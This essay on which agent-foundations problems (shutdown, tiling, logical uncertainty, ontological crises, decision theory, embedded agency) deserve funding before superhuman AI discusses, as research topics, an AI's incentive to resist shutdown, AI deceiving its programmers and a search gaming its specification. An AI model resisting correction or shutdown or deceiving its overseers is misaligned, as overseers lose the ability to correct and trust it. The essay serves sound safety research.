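# Which neglected agent-foundations problems to revive before superhuman agents arrive

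## The problems that were set aside and why they are being reconsidered

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents in general, to learn what would make a powerful agent safe. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or, barely, a thermostat. Researchers worry about superhuman agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals in the world better than the best human experts across nearly all tasks. Much of the field took shape in the early 2010s, when no such system seemed close. It lost most of its share of attention once alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, began to work mainly on language models.

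In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to state the problem that an ideal agent would solve before anyone had to judge a real one. They used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by building the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards from the ends. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein also argued that testing alone would not be enough, because a capable search finds solutions that its makers never imagined. In a 2002 experiment they cited, an evolutionary algorithm had to make an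 oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

### The basic tools

Most of the theory describes an agent by what it prefers and what it believes. On the side of preference, the basic object is a *lottery*, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a traveller's flight closes in 60 minutes. The motorway takes 30 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes otherwise, while the back road always takes 50. Each road is a lottery. To compare them, give every outcome *x* a number *u(x)*, its utility, weight each number by the outcome's probability *p*, and add:

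EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The sum is the lottery's *expected utility*. If catching the flight counts as 1 and missing it as 0, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.9 and the back road has 1. The traveller should take the back road, even though the motorway's average time of 36 minutes is faster.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one must never reverse their order (independence), and no outcome can be infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). Because of this theorem, theorists often treat "rational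 agent" and "expected-utility maximiser" as the same thing. Some research on shutdown starts by giving up completeness.

A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, which is a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence was under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they total 1. For example, an agent might draw a coin at random from a bag in which one coin in ten has two heads and the rest are fair, then toss three heads in a row. The two-headed coin had a prior of 10% and was certain to give this result, while a fair coin had a 1/8 chance of giving it. The new probability that the coin has two heads is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or about 47%. For an agent that might face any environment, Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 a prior over every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler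 ones.

A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements in a fixed symbolic language, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Much of agent foundations uses Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because every step of a formal proof is mechanical, a program called a *proof checker* can verify it. Lean is a widely used one. A checker establishes that the proof proves the statement as written, but not that the statement captures what somebody wanted to know. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The gap between the written statement and the intended one is wide in agent foundations, where much of the difficulty lies in defining words like "safe".

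### Six candidate problems

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but that you haven't had time to compute. The clues of a Sudoku determine every square, but someone halfway through the puzzle may reasonably think a 7 is more likely than a 4 in the corner. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent that opinion, because it assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of each hypothesis and would therefore give each digit a probability of 0 or 1. Any agent that thinks through a plan or predicts what a program will do faces the same kind of uncertainty. The problem is to specify what makes reasoning under it trustworthy.

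An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts, and does not undermine, its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. An expected-utility maximiser with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it will achieve little once it is off. Researchers study a simplified version called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

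An agent that rewrites itself or builds a smarter agent cannot check in advance every decision its successor will make, because a successor whose every decision it could check would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, as a founder must when she hands her firm to someone better at business than she is, and that includes trusting the successor to choose the next one well. *Tiling* is the property of an agent design that approves successors of the same design, generation after generation, without losing its safety criterion. The natural argument for approving such a successor is "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound". This argument fails in formal logic because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

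An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its model of the world with one in which the terms of its goal no longer appear. A child who has resolved to be good for Father Christmas, and then learns that he isn't real, must work out what, if anything, the resolution now requires. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a goal about the amount of diamond in the world, with "diamond" defined as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent comes to model the world in quantum physics, it needs a way to locate the atoms of the old definition in the new model, and nobody has given a general method for doing so.

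Problems in decision theory arise when other people's choices correlate with one's own without being caused by them. For example, a voter who reasons that one vote never changes an election knows that thousands of like-minded people are reasoning the same way and will probably vote or stay home together. The problem is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, neither can influence the other, yet they must choose alike. Standard causal reasoning still recommends defection. To do better, the agent needs *logical counterfactuals*, statements about what would follow if a fixed algorithm had an output that it does not in fact have. It is also unclear what should count as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent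 that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that does the same thing only 98% of the time.

*Embedded agency* describes an agent that is part of the world it models, smaller than that world, and made of parts that it or others can change. For example, someone planning their day spends part of the day on the plan, and the plan can't hold as much detail as the day. Solomonoff's model omits these conditions. Its agent sits outside the environment and receives one bit of observation at a time, and nothing in the environment can alter it. The open question is what it means to learn and choose well when the agent isn't separate from its environment.

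The six problems are interdependent. Soares and Fallenstein thought that theories of embedded learning and of counterfactuals would both need an account of logical uncertainty first. An agent that judges a smarter successor also faces logical uncertainty, because it is reasoning about computations it cannot run. A result on one problem can therefore be worth more or less than it looks in isolation.

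### How the agenda arose and lost its place

The list comes mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up in 2000. MIRI made agent foundations a main focus in 2013. It released Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, on 23 December 2014, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). A later version added the words "agent foundations" to the title. The agenda includes all six problems, some under older names such as "Vingean reflection" for trust in smarter successors. It also includes the problem of learning human values, which is hardly neglected today, since AI companies routinely train their models on human ratings of the models' answers.

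Soares and Fallenstein picked topics that they judged tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment, and unsafe to delegate to AI systems. They reasoned that nobody can safely hand a problem to an agent with incentives to deceive its programmers, and that handing over a crucial task is risky before understanding exactly what it is.

Later work revised the list of problems. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, published "Embedded Agency", which recast many of the separate problems as consequences of an agent being part of its world. The *Agent Foundations* topic index on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appears, dates the full text to 15 November 2018.

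By then MIRI had moved its main effort elsewhere. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a more engineering-heavy line of alignment research, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". His judgment was about that work, not agent foundations. The agent-foundations team kept its size in 2021 and 2022, though MIRI made no effort to enlarge it. MIRI decided to turn to policy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) put public communication and policy change first. Demski left that August. In December MIRI (2024) explained that it had changed direction because alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had also found policymakers more receptive than it expected.

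The 2014 agenda is about agent designs, as though somebody would write down the agent's preferences and rules of inference. Meanwhile, companies trained neural networks on vast amounts of data instead. As Levine notes, their own engineers often cannot follow these systems' thinking except by reading the text the models produce while they reason. A theorem about an agent with a stated utility function and prior does not obviously apply to a network in which nobody wrote either. MIRI did not give this as its reason for leaving the work, but it helps explain why so few others took it up.

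The slow progress seems to be only weak evidence against the problems themselves. One reader of MIRI's announcement replied that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success proved little. But such a small effort could not show that the problems are solvable either. Some work also continued, and LessWrong's index lists new posts up to February 2026 and a conference at Carnegie Mellon University planned for that year.

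### Why the question reopened in 2026

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. This matters much more for old problems that stalled for lack of a proof than for those that stalled for lack of a definition. Some of the old agenda is already in a form that machines can handle. Levine cites work by Duclaux and colleagues that formalizes in Lean the theory of programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and uses an automated pipeline to write the proofs.

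Time looks short, since Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory, says superintelligence "may be developed in the next few years". More money is available than before. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a single award about twenty times MIRI's highest annual spending between 2019 and 2023. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, has co-founded a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will begin its first full research semester in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The Logic reports that the institute has $10 million in initial funding.

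Mathematicians are looking for something to do. In August a group of leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices to discuss what work AI would leave them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong thread, an academic mathematician described colleagues who ask "So what should I do now?" and get no good answer. The poster mainly hoped to keep them from joining AI companies before hearing the arguments about extinction risk, and more ambitiously to recruit them to alignment. The replies soon turned to what such recruits would work on. One commenter recalled that MIRI had once tried to divide alignment into problems for mathematicians, but didn't know which problems "are still open and seem to matter" and wanted somebody to organise them.

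The answers differed. A former researcher doubted that anyone could usefully direct newcomers to the parts that matter, and guessed that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would fall far short. Another participant found many of the problems ill-defined or too hard. This participant argued that programs vary so much that general theorems about them tend to be out of reach, and that logical counterfactuals concern things that do not exist, so someone must first do the philosophical work of listing the properties they should have. A working mathematician agreed. These objections are to particular problems more than to the field, and they apply most to decision theory, embedded agency and ontological crises, which the participant named as full of ill-defined questions.

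Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, was collecting problems for an alignment theory conference. In the same thread, Levine announced a public repository with more than 100 pages of open problems that AI models had generated under eight research agendas. Nobody in the thread ranked the problems by priority. Ranking is more necessary as the list grows, since AI can now produce plausible open problems faster than people can judge whether they matter.

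Few people can make that judgement yet. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 staff in two years, but across many areas besides agent foundations, and Tsimerman's institute plans to host up to 30 mathematics faculty for a semester. Compute is easier to buy and can be applied to many well-stated conjectures at once, but Soares and Fallenstein's warning about delegation still applies to the earlier step of deciding what to prove. A funder or research director with a handful of such people and a compute budget must now choose which of the six problems get both, which get only compute, and which have to wait.

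## Criteria for choosing which problems to take up

Work on one of the six problems is worth funding if it makes a good outcome more likely. Work on a deep problem can fail this test, for example because somebody else will solve it anyway or because the answer will come too late to matter. Six criteria cover the main ways good research can turn out to be useless, and a funder can judge each one separately.

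### The criteria and how to apply them

If AI keeps improving, AI systems will eventually do most alignment research, and humans will no longer be able to check most of it themselves. Humans must solve some problems before this *hand-over* and can leave others to the AI. The test for each problem is whether the makers of a corrigible AI that is better at research than any human could safely give it that problem. They could probably let it work out how to share the resources of distant galaxies, but they couldn't ask it how to make it corrigible, because they would already have to trust its answer.

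A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a LessWrong post about which safety problems deserve attention, thought that most of the philosophical problems Dai cares about could wait in this way, but warned that public pressure might lead whoever decides when and how to correct the AI to replace right answers with wrong ones. Another participant argued that many philosophical problems only matter at such high levels of capability that human work on them makes no difference. Both arguments depend on having a corrigible AI, so they strengthen the case for working on the shutdown problem and weaken the case for much of the rest. They also depend on the AI being competent at philosophy.

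The next criterion is how much the new work would raise the chance of getting a usable answer in time, meaning a definition, theorem or method good enough for somebody to act on. Applying it requires a deadline for the answer, a list of the people who will work on the problem anyway, and estimates of their chance of success with and without the extra staff. Work that raises the chance from 49% to 50% adds no more than work that raises it from zero to 1%.

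A problem is much easier to work on if it is stated precisely enough that two researchers would agree, before anyone starts, on what would count as a solution. In the strictest case, they could write the statement in Lean. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) gives an example of what AI can do with such a statement. A researcher at Resolution wanted a formal version of the resolution of singularities, a major theorem of algebraic geometry that mathematicians had proved decades earlier. The researcher and a group of AI agents wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. The agents then produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Agents could not do the same for ontological crises today, whatever the budget, because nobody can say what they should prove. A problem without a precise statement may still deserve support, but it needs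 people who are good at finding definitions much more than it needs compute.

A result should also apply to trained neural networks. Researchers can check this by listing the assumptions of the hoped-for theorem and saying how each could be verified in a real network or trained into one. Work on heuristic arguments, which give best estimates of mathematical quantities without proof, meets this criterion well. The current goal of that work, according to Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, is to predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. A theorem about an agent with an explicit utility function meets the criterion poorly, unless somebody shows that networks behave as if they had one. An impossibility theorem is easier to apply because it covers every system that meets its conditions, regardless of how the system was built.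 A close fit to present networks can also become a weakness. The review describes a small research programme, High-Actuation Spaces, whose members expect current methods of inspecting networks to stop working if later AI runs on a different kind of hardware.

Whether builders would use the answer depends partly on how much money, time and capability they would lose by acting on it. To estimate this, researchers can name a specific decision about training or deployment that the answer would change. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post thought that leaders already understand the alignment problem and ignore it because they would lose too much by waiting, so researchers should look for something that requires little sacrifice. What builders want today may also be a poor guide to what they will want later. According to another participant, the researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in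 a 2023 talk that researchers work on problems that AI companies overlook now but will recognise by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI, so that the research is ready when they want it.

The last criterion is how many people already work on the problem. The number of full-time researchers, including those whom new organisations are about to hire, is a better measure than the number of blog posts, because two people can write a long list of posts. A tenth researcher usually adds more than a hundredth, since more of the obvious ideas are still untried. But a low number can also mean that capable people looked at the problem and gave up. A funder can often find out whether that is the reason by asking a few people who stopped working on it.

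### One expression for the value of work now

The criteria combine into a product:

value of work now = P(an answer is needed before hand-over) × [P(usable answer in time with the work) − P(the same without it)] × P(builders use it) × harm averted

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the third factor is the chance that builders use an answer, given that a usable one exists and they need it. A precise problem statement raises the chance of success if the work is done, while the number of people already on the problem mainly affects the chance of success without that work. Relevance to neural networks could count toward either "usable" or "builders use it", and an assessor must choose one to avoid counting it twice.

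Suppose problem A is precisely stated and has a fairly practical use, while problem B is vaguer but more fundamental. Solving either would avert the same amount of harm, so harm doesn't affect the comparison. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Problem A | Problem B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer is needed before hand-over | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gain in the chance of a usable answer | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 |
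| Builders use it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.0012 | 7.5 |

Problem A comes out 7.5 times as valuable, although an answer to B is twice as likely to be needed. A scores higher because of its larger gain in the chance of a usable answer. If that gain were 0.01 for both problems, A would score 0.0015 and the two would be nearly level. Raising the estimate of B's importance cannot close the gap alone, because B would score only 0.002 even if an answer to it were certain to be needed.

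The gain is also the hardest factor to estimate. Nobody can tell a 1% improvement from a 3% improvement by introspection, and theorists who want funding have reasons to be optimistic. Trying a range of estimates helps. If B's gain could be anything from 0.001 to 0.05, its value lies between 0.00012 and 0.006, still below A's 0.009. A therefore ranks above B across that whole range, though an equally large error in the estimate for A could reverse the order.

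The expression also leaves out how much work each problem takes. If A needs ten researcher-years and B needs one, A yields 0.0009 per researcher-year and B yields 0.0012, so B now ranks above A. A funder should divide by the scarcest resource, which in agent foundations is usually the time of people who can judge definitions.

### Legible and illegible problems

The product can't be negative if the work can only raise the chance of success, but Dai disputes that assumption. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and officials can see and understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, while the problem looks unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI without a solution to it. Legibility is a spectrum, which Dai simplifies to these two categories.

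Dai assumes that leaders will wait to deploy AI until the legible problems, the ones they can see, are solved. Solving one therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible problems, which don't delay deployment. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work on making AI more capable. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback. These problems are also likely to be neglected, since funders and researchers often miss the same problems that leaders do.

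Making an illegible problem legible is then almost as good as solving it, because leaders who understand the problem will wait for a solution. Dai goes further and ranks this above working on illegible problems directly, since companies are unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem they don't recognise. In the discussion he added that work on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once somebody has made the problem legible, because further progress on it then speeds up deployment while other illegible problems remain. He advised organisations to change direction when that happens instead of continuing out of habit.

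Suppose, for example, that leaders will deploy as soon as researchers solve a certain legible problem, which will take five years, or four with extra funding. Each year there is also a 10% chance that somebody solves an illegible problem the leaders know nothing about. The chance of solving it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over five years but only 34% over four, so the extra funding makes a safe deployment about seven percentage points less likely. If leaders will instead deploy after four years regardless, the illegible problem has a 34% chance of being solved with or without the funding, and the funding gets the legible problem solved before they deploy.

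So the argument depends on whether leaders would wait, and many participants doubted they would. One called this premise "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third cited Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. This participant argued that no company would delay its AI because of a mediocre specification of how the model should behave, so without Carlsmith the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

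One reply was that current releases aren't very dangerous, so companies' behaviour now is weak evidence of what they would do with a visibly dangerous system. Dai responded by narrowing his claim to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". His argument still holds, but it applies to far fewer problems. His examples of problems that do hold up releases include models that express a desire for human extinction or help terrorists build bioweapons, and none of the six problems is close to those.

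Other participants thought that problems are often neglected for good reason. The critic of the halt assumption welcomed lists of neglected problems but suspected this would be true of many entries. If more legible problems tend to be more important, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. A related reply was that Dai compares equally tractable problems, but problems usually become more tractable as they become more visible, because researchers can then run experiments on them.

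In a footnote, Dai reports a reply from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that a less legible problem can have a more legible one as a prerequisite. Christiano's example was the alignment of AI systems far more capable than today's, for which researchers may first need to learn how to align current models. On this view, work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, builds knowledge for the harder problem. Dai would dispute the details and ask whether less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another participant thought that this kind of training had made the illegible problems worse. The strength of Christiano's argument therefore depends on how the two problems are connected in each case, and a funder should expect an applicant to explain the connection.

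Official priority lists offer a rough test of legibility. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May 2026, updated the previous year's list in response to developments such as more capable autonomous agents and growing misuse. A list revised in this way will tend to miss problems that only appear in systems nobody has built. A participant in Dai's thread named this as one of four sources of illegibility, along with conceptual difficulty, a mistaken assumption about existing systems, and political or emotional inconvenience. Most of agent foundations is illegible for the first two reasons, but the shutdown problem is easier to explain because everybody understands an off switch.

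Dai's argument thus favours agent foundations over more visible safety work, but it helps less in ranking the six problems. It also broadens what counts as success. A team might prove that no agent of some common type will reliably accept shutdown, and explain the result in terms an executive can follow. If leaders respond by waiting, that delay may be worth nearly as much as a design that does accept shutdown. The factor for builders' use should therefore include the chance that builders delay because they understand the problem.

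Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists problems he has tried to explain over the years, including the manipulation of humans by AI and the corrupting effects of power that AI might give people. He finds it hard to believe that all of them can be made legible to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. He suggests that it may be more effective to convince decision-makers that important problems they cannot see probably exist, which does not require a theorem.

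### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders already use a simpler scheme, which scores a problem by its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, popularised a version in which the three factors multiply. The scheme comes from a calculation about one more unit of resources. Let *I* be the value of solving the whole problem, *R* the resources it receives now, and *p(r)* the share of it that resources *r* would solve. One more unit is then worth *I* times the slope of *p* at *R*, and the scheme splits that slope in two:

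value of one more unit = I × T × (1/R), where T = R × p′(R)

Here *T* is tractability, the progress that comes from a given percentage increase in resources, and 1/*R* is neglectedness. The two *R*s cancel, so neglectedness adds nothing to a direct estimate of the slope. It is useful only if *T* is easier to estimate than the slope.

For example, suppose ten people work on problem X and a hundred on problem Y, and 10% more effort would solve another 0.5% of either. One extra person is a 10% increase for X and a 1% increase for Y, so that person would solve 0.5% of X or 0.05% of Y. But perhaps only ten people work on X because dozens of others tried it and got nowhere. *T* could then easily be ten times lower for X, which would cancel X's tenfold advantage.

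A small number of researchers is evidence that a problem is neglected, which favours taking it up, but also that it is intractable, which counts against it. An assessor who scores tractability by intuition and then adds a bonus for neglect has counted only the favourable evidence. The error is worse if the assessor also assumes that an unexplored problem must have easy results left, because this counts neglect in the problem's favour twice when the cause may be intractability. *Against neglectedness* criticises 80,000 Hours for giving neglectedness more weight than it deserves. Agent foundations is especially prone to this error because few people work on it and several of its problems have resisted those who tried.

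The scheme's scores also don't account for deadlines. Two equally important problems with the same *p(r)* get the same score if each needs 50 researcher-years. But fifty people working in parallel might be able to finish one within a year, while the other might need five people for ten years because each step depends on the one before. If hand-over comes in three years, the slower problem is worth nothing under the value expression unless unfinished work has some value of its own. The scheme also gives full credit for solving a problem that a corrigible AI could solve later with little effort.

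Neglectedness is still a reasonable way to cut a list of hundreds of problems down to a few dozen, because counting the people working on a problem is easier than estimating probabilities. When only six problems are left, it is practical for a funder to estimate the difference that new work would make.

### How many people work on these problems

The best published estimates are from 2025, and they are rough. Arb Research covered the year to 30 November 2025, used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. It counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers make one. Its categories do not match the six problems exactly, but the nearest ones are these:

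| Problem | Nearest entry in the review | Full-time equivalents | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5 |
| Shutdown | Behavior alignment theory | 1–10 | 6 |
| Shutdown | Other corrigibility | 1–10 | 1 |
| Trust in successors | Tiling agents | 1–10 | 1 |
| Ontological crises | Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 5 |
| Decision theory and embedded agency | Agent foundations | No estimate | 8 |

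Adding up the ranges would overstate the total, because some people appear in more than one entry. For example, Abram Demski is the only person named under tiling and also appears under agent foundations. The six entries name 22 different people, though the lists are incomplete. By comparison, the review estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents do the routine work of adjusting models by optimising their output, and that 50 to 150 work on synthetic training data for alignment.

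*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations rather than research topics. It finds 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical organisations, and models that number as growing by 21% a year. Three of these organisations are labelled "agent foundations": Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together they make up 1.3% of the full-time equivalents. MIRI, with ten people, left the technical count in 2024.

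Both surveys probably miss people. The growth analysis describes its figures as intuitive guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% too low. The surveys also define the field differently, since one counts almost as many people in a single kind of work as the other counts in the whole field. Counting organisations can easily miss independent researchers, and Arb Research admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", which is a serious bias for this purpose. Still, even if agent foundations had twice as many people as the growth analysis estimates and the total stayed the same, its share would be below 3%.

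These numbers are quickly going out of date. Resolution, Tsimerman's institute and RESI (the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence) all started in 2026. RESI's founders, who come from cryptography and other fields, want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secrecy, by turning vague goals into precise definitions, building mechanisms with provable guarantees and finding out what is impossible. Public funding has grown too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and has since announced its first 60 grants and raised the total support to £27 million. OpenAI, which contributes to the programme, says that projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million. Its contribution shows that a company building AI takes some interest in outside research, but doesn't commit OpenAI to using the results.

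Not all of this adds people to the six problems. Resolution drew its first researchers partly from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an interpretability group, so some of its growth comes from people moving within the field. The theorem it formalized belongs to a programme on how neural networks generalise, which is not one of the six. Newcomers who want provable guarantees will probably go first to problems that already have a mathematical form, such as heuristic arguments and some versions of shutdown. For those problems, a funder should raise its estimate of what will happen without new money. Tiling, ontological crises and logical counterfactuals may continue to have almost as few researchers as they did in 2025. For these, the harder thing to estimate is how much a few extra people could achieve.

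## How short timelines change the value of unfinished theory

How much a few extra people could achieve depends on how long they have. All six problems are still open after more than a decade. If superhuman agents arrive in one to three years, a theory that needs another twenty years will come too late to help, and the people who could work on it should work on something that will be useful sooner.

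### How soon hand-over may come

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They think this will likely happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. The second is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and close to a superhuman agent. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The date of the superhuman researcher matters more to theorists, because a company that relied on AI for its research would probably hand over alignment research too.

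Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator with unusually good access to the company, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration. This surprised the forecasters, since three months earlier even the most aggressive of them had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of that size by November. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines "haven't changed much". Because the forecast has moved so far in three months, it could also move back.

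Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed the findings but later concluded that Anthropic may owe much of its speed to extra computing power for experiments. Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli also argues that AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to become superhuman at everything else. In that case, hand-over might come years before the first superhuman agent.

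Other forecasts are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much slower forecasts, from its April and May 2026 survey results for AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The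 superforecasters' median was 2047.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since AI could take over AI research well before it outperforms most lawyers and accountants. But the panel has also underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same error across 18 months of forecasts, with superforecasters further off than AI experts. A funder should therefore take hand-over within three years seriously, but cannot treat it as settled.

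### Why an unfinished theory might still help

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that this work is worth doing even though humans may never finish it. Once AI systems begin to do alignment research, people can direct them to any line of research that someone has already described, even a very incomplete one, by using the description as a prompt. Without such a description, they must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Partial progress also helps people understand the problem, which lets them choose better directions and guide the AI more effectively. It therefore keeps its value under short timelines, even where humans alone would have needed decades to reach anything practical.

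Nesov thinks unfinished work on agent foundations and decision theory can be valuable even if capable AIs will have only a short time to build on it. Similarly, a family that will have a brilliant architect for just one week next year will get a much better house if they spend this year working out how they want to live and why their last two plans failed. By contrast, research on the inner workings of language models, or on how to use untrustworthy AI safely, may have practical uses soon even if AIs never continue it.

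His argument assumes that AIs doing research will need direction, and some evidence supports this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes attempts in early 2026 to automate small safety projects. The biggest obstacle was the models' poor judgement. They made bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. On large software projects, the author expected that a human could help a lot by occasionally spending 15 minutes giving the AI tips. Models have improved since, but a field that still lacks definitions requires more judgement.

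If Nesov is right, theorists should also aim for different results. One commenter on his post concluded that the most important things to produce before hand-over are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work at all. For tiling, researchers might write down the properties that trust in a successor should have, small cases where any acceptable theory must give a particular answer, and a list of failed proposals and why each failed. A long proof about a special case would be worth less, since AI could probably produce it later.

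### Whether anyone would have the AI do it

In the discussion of Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that a company's AI systems will pursue a line of research only if the company's leaders want it or defer to AI systems that choose it. If leaders don't respect the theory, the human work will probably have been wasted. Jurkovic advised researchers to build credibility and to agree on how their work would make AI safer. Theorists with good credentials might also end up supervising large numbers of AI researchers, in a period when AI can carry out research but not manage it.

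John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that company leaders hardly matter. He argued that no company stays far ahead for long, and that outsiders can run the research themselves if at least one company sells access to its models. On this view, theorists should practise working with AI instead of courting executives. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies also control most of the computing power and would spend a growing share of it on their own research. Alignment theory would then fall behind the work that makes AI more capable, and finishing it sooner would not help if dangerous AI also came sooner. Wentworth doubted that a shortage of compute would hold alignment research back. The low cost of Resolution's formalization suggests he is right about work that somebody has already stated precisely.

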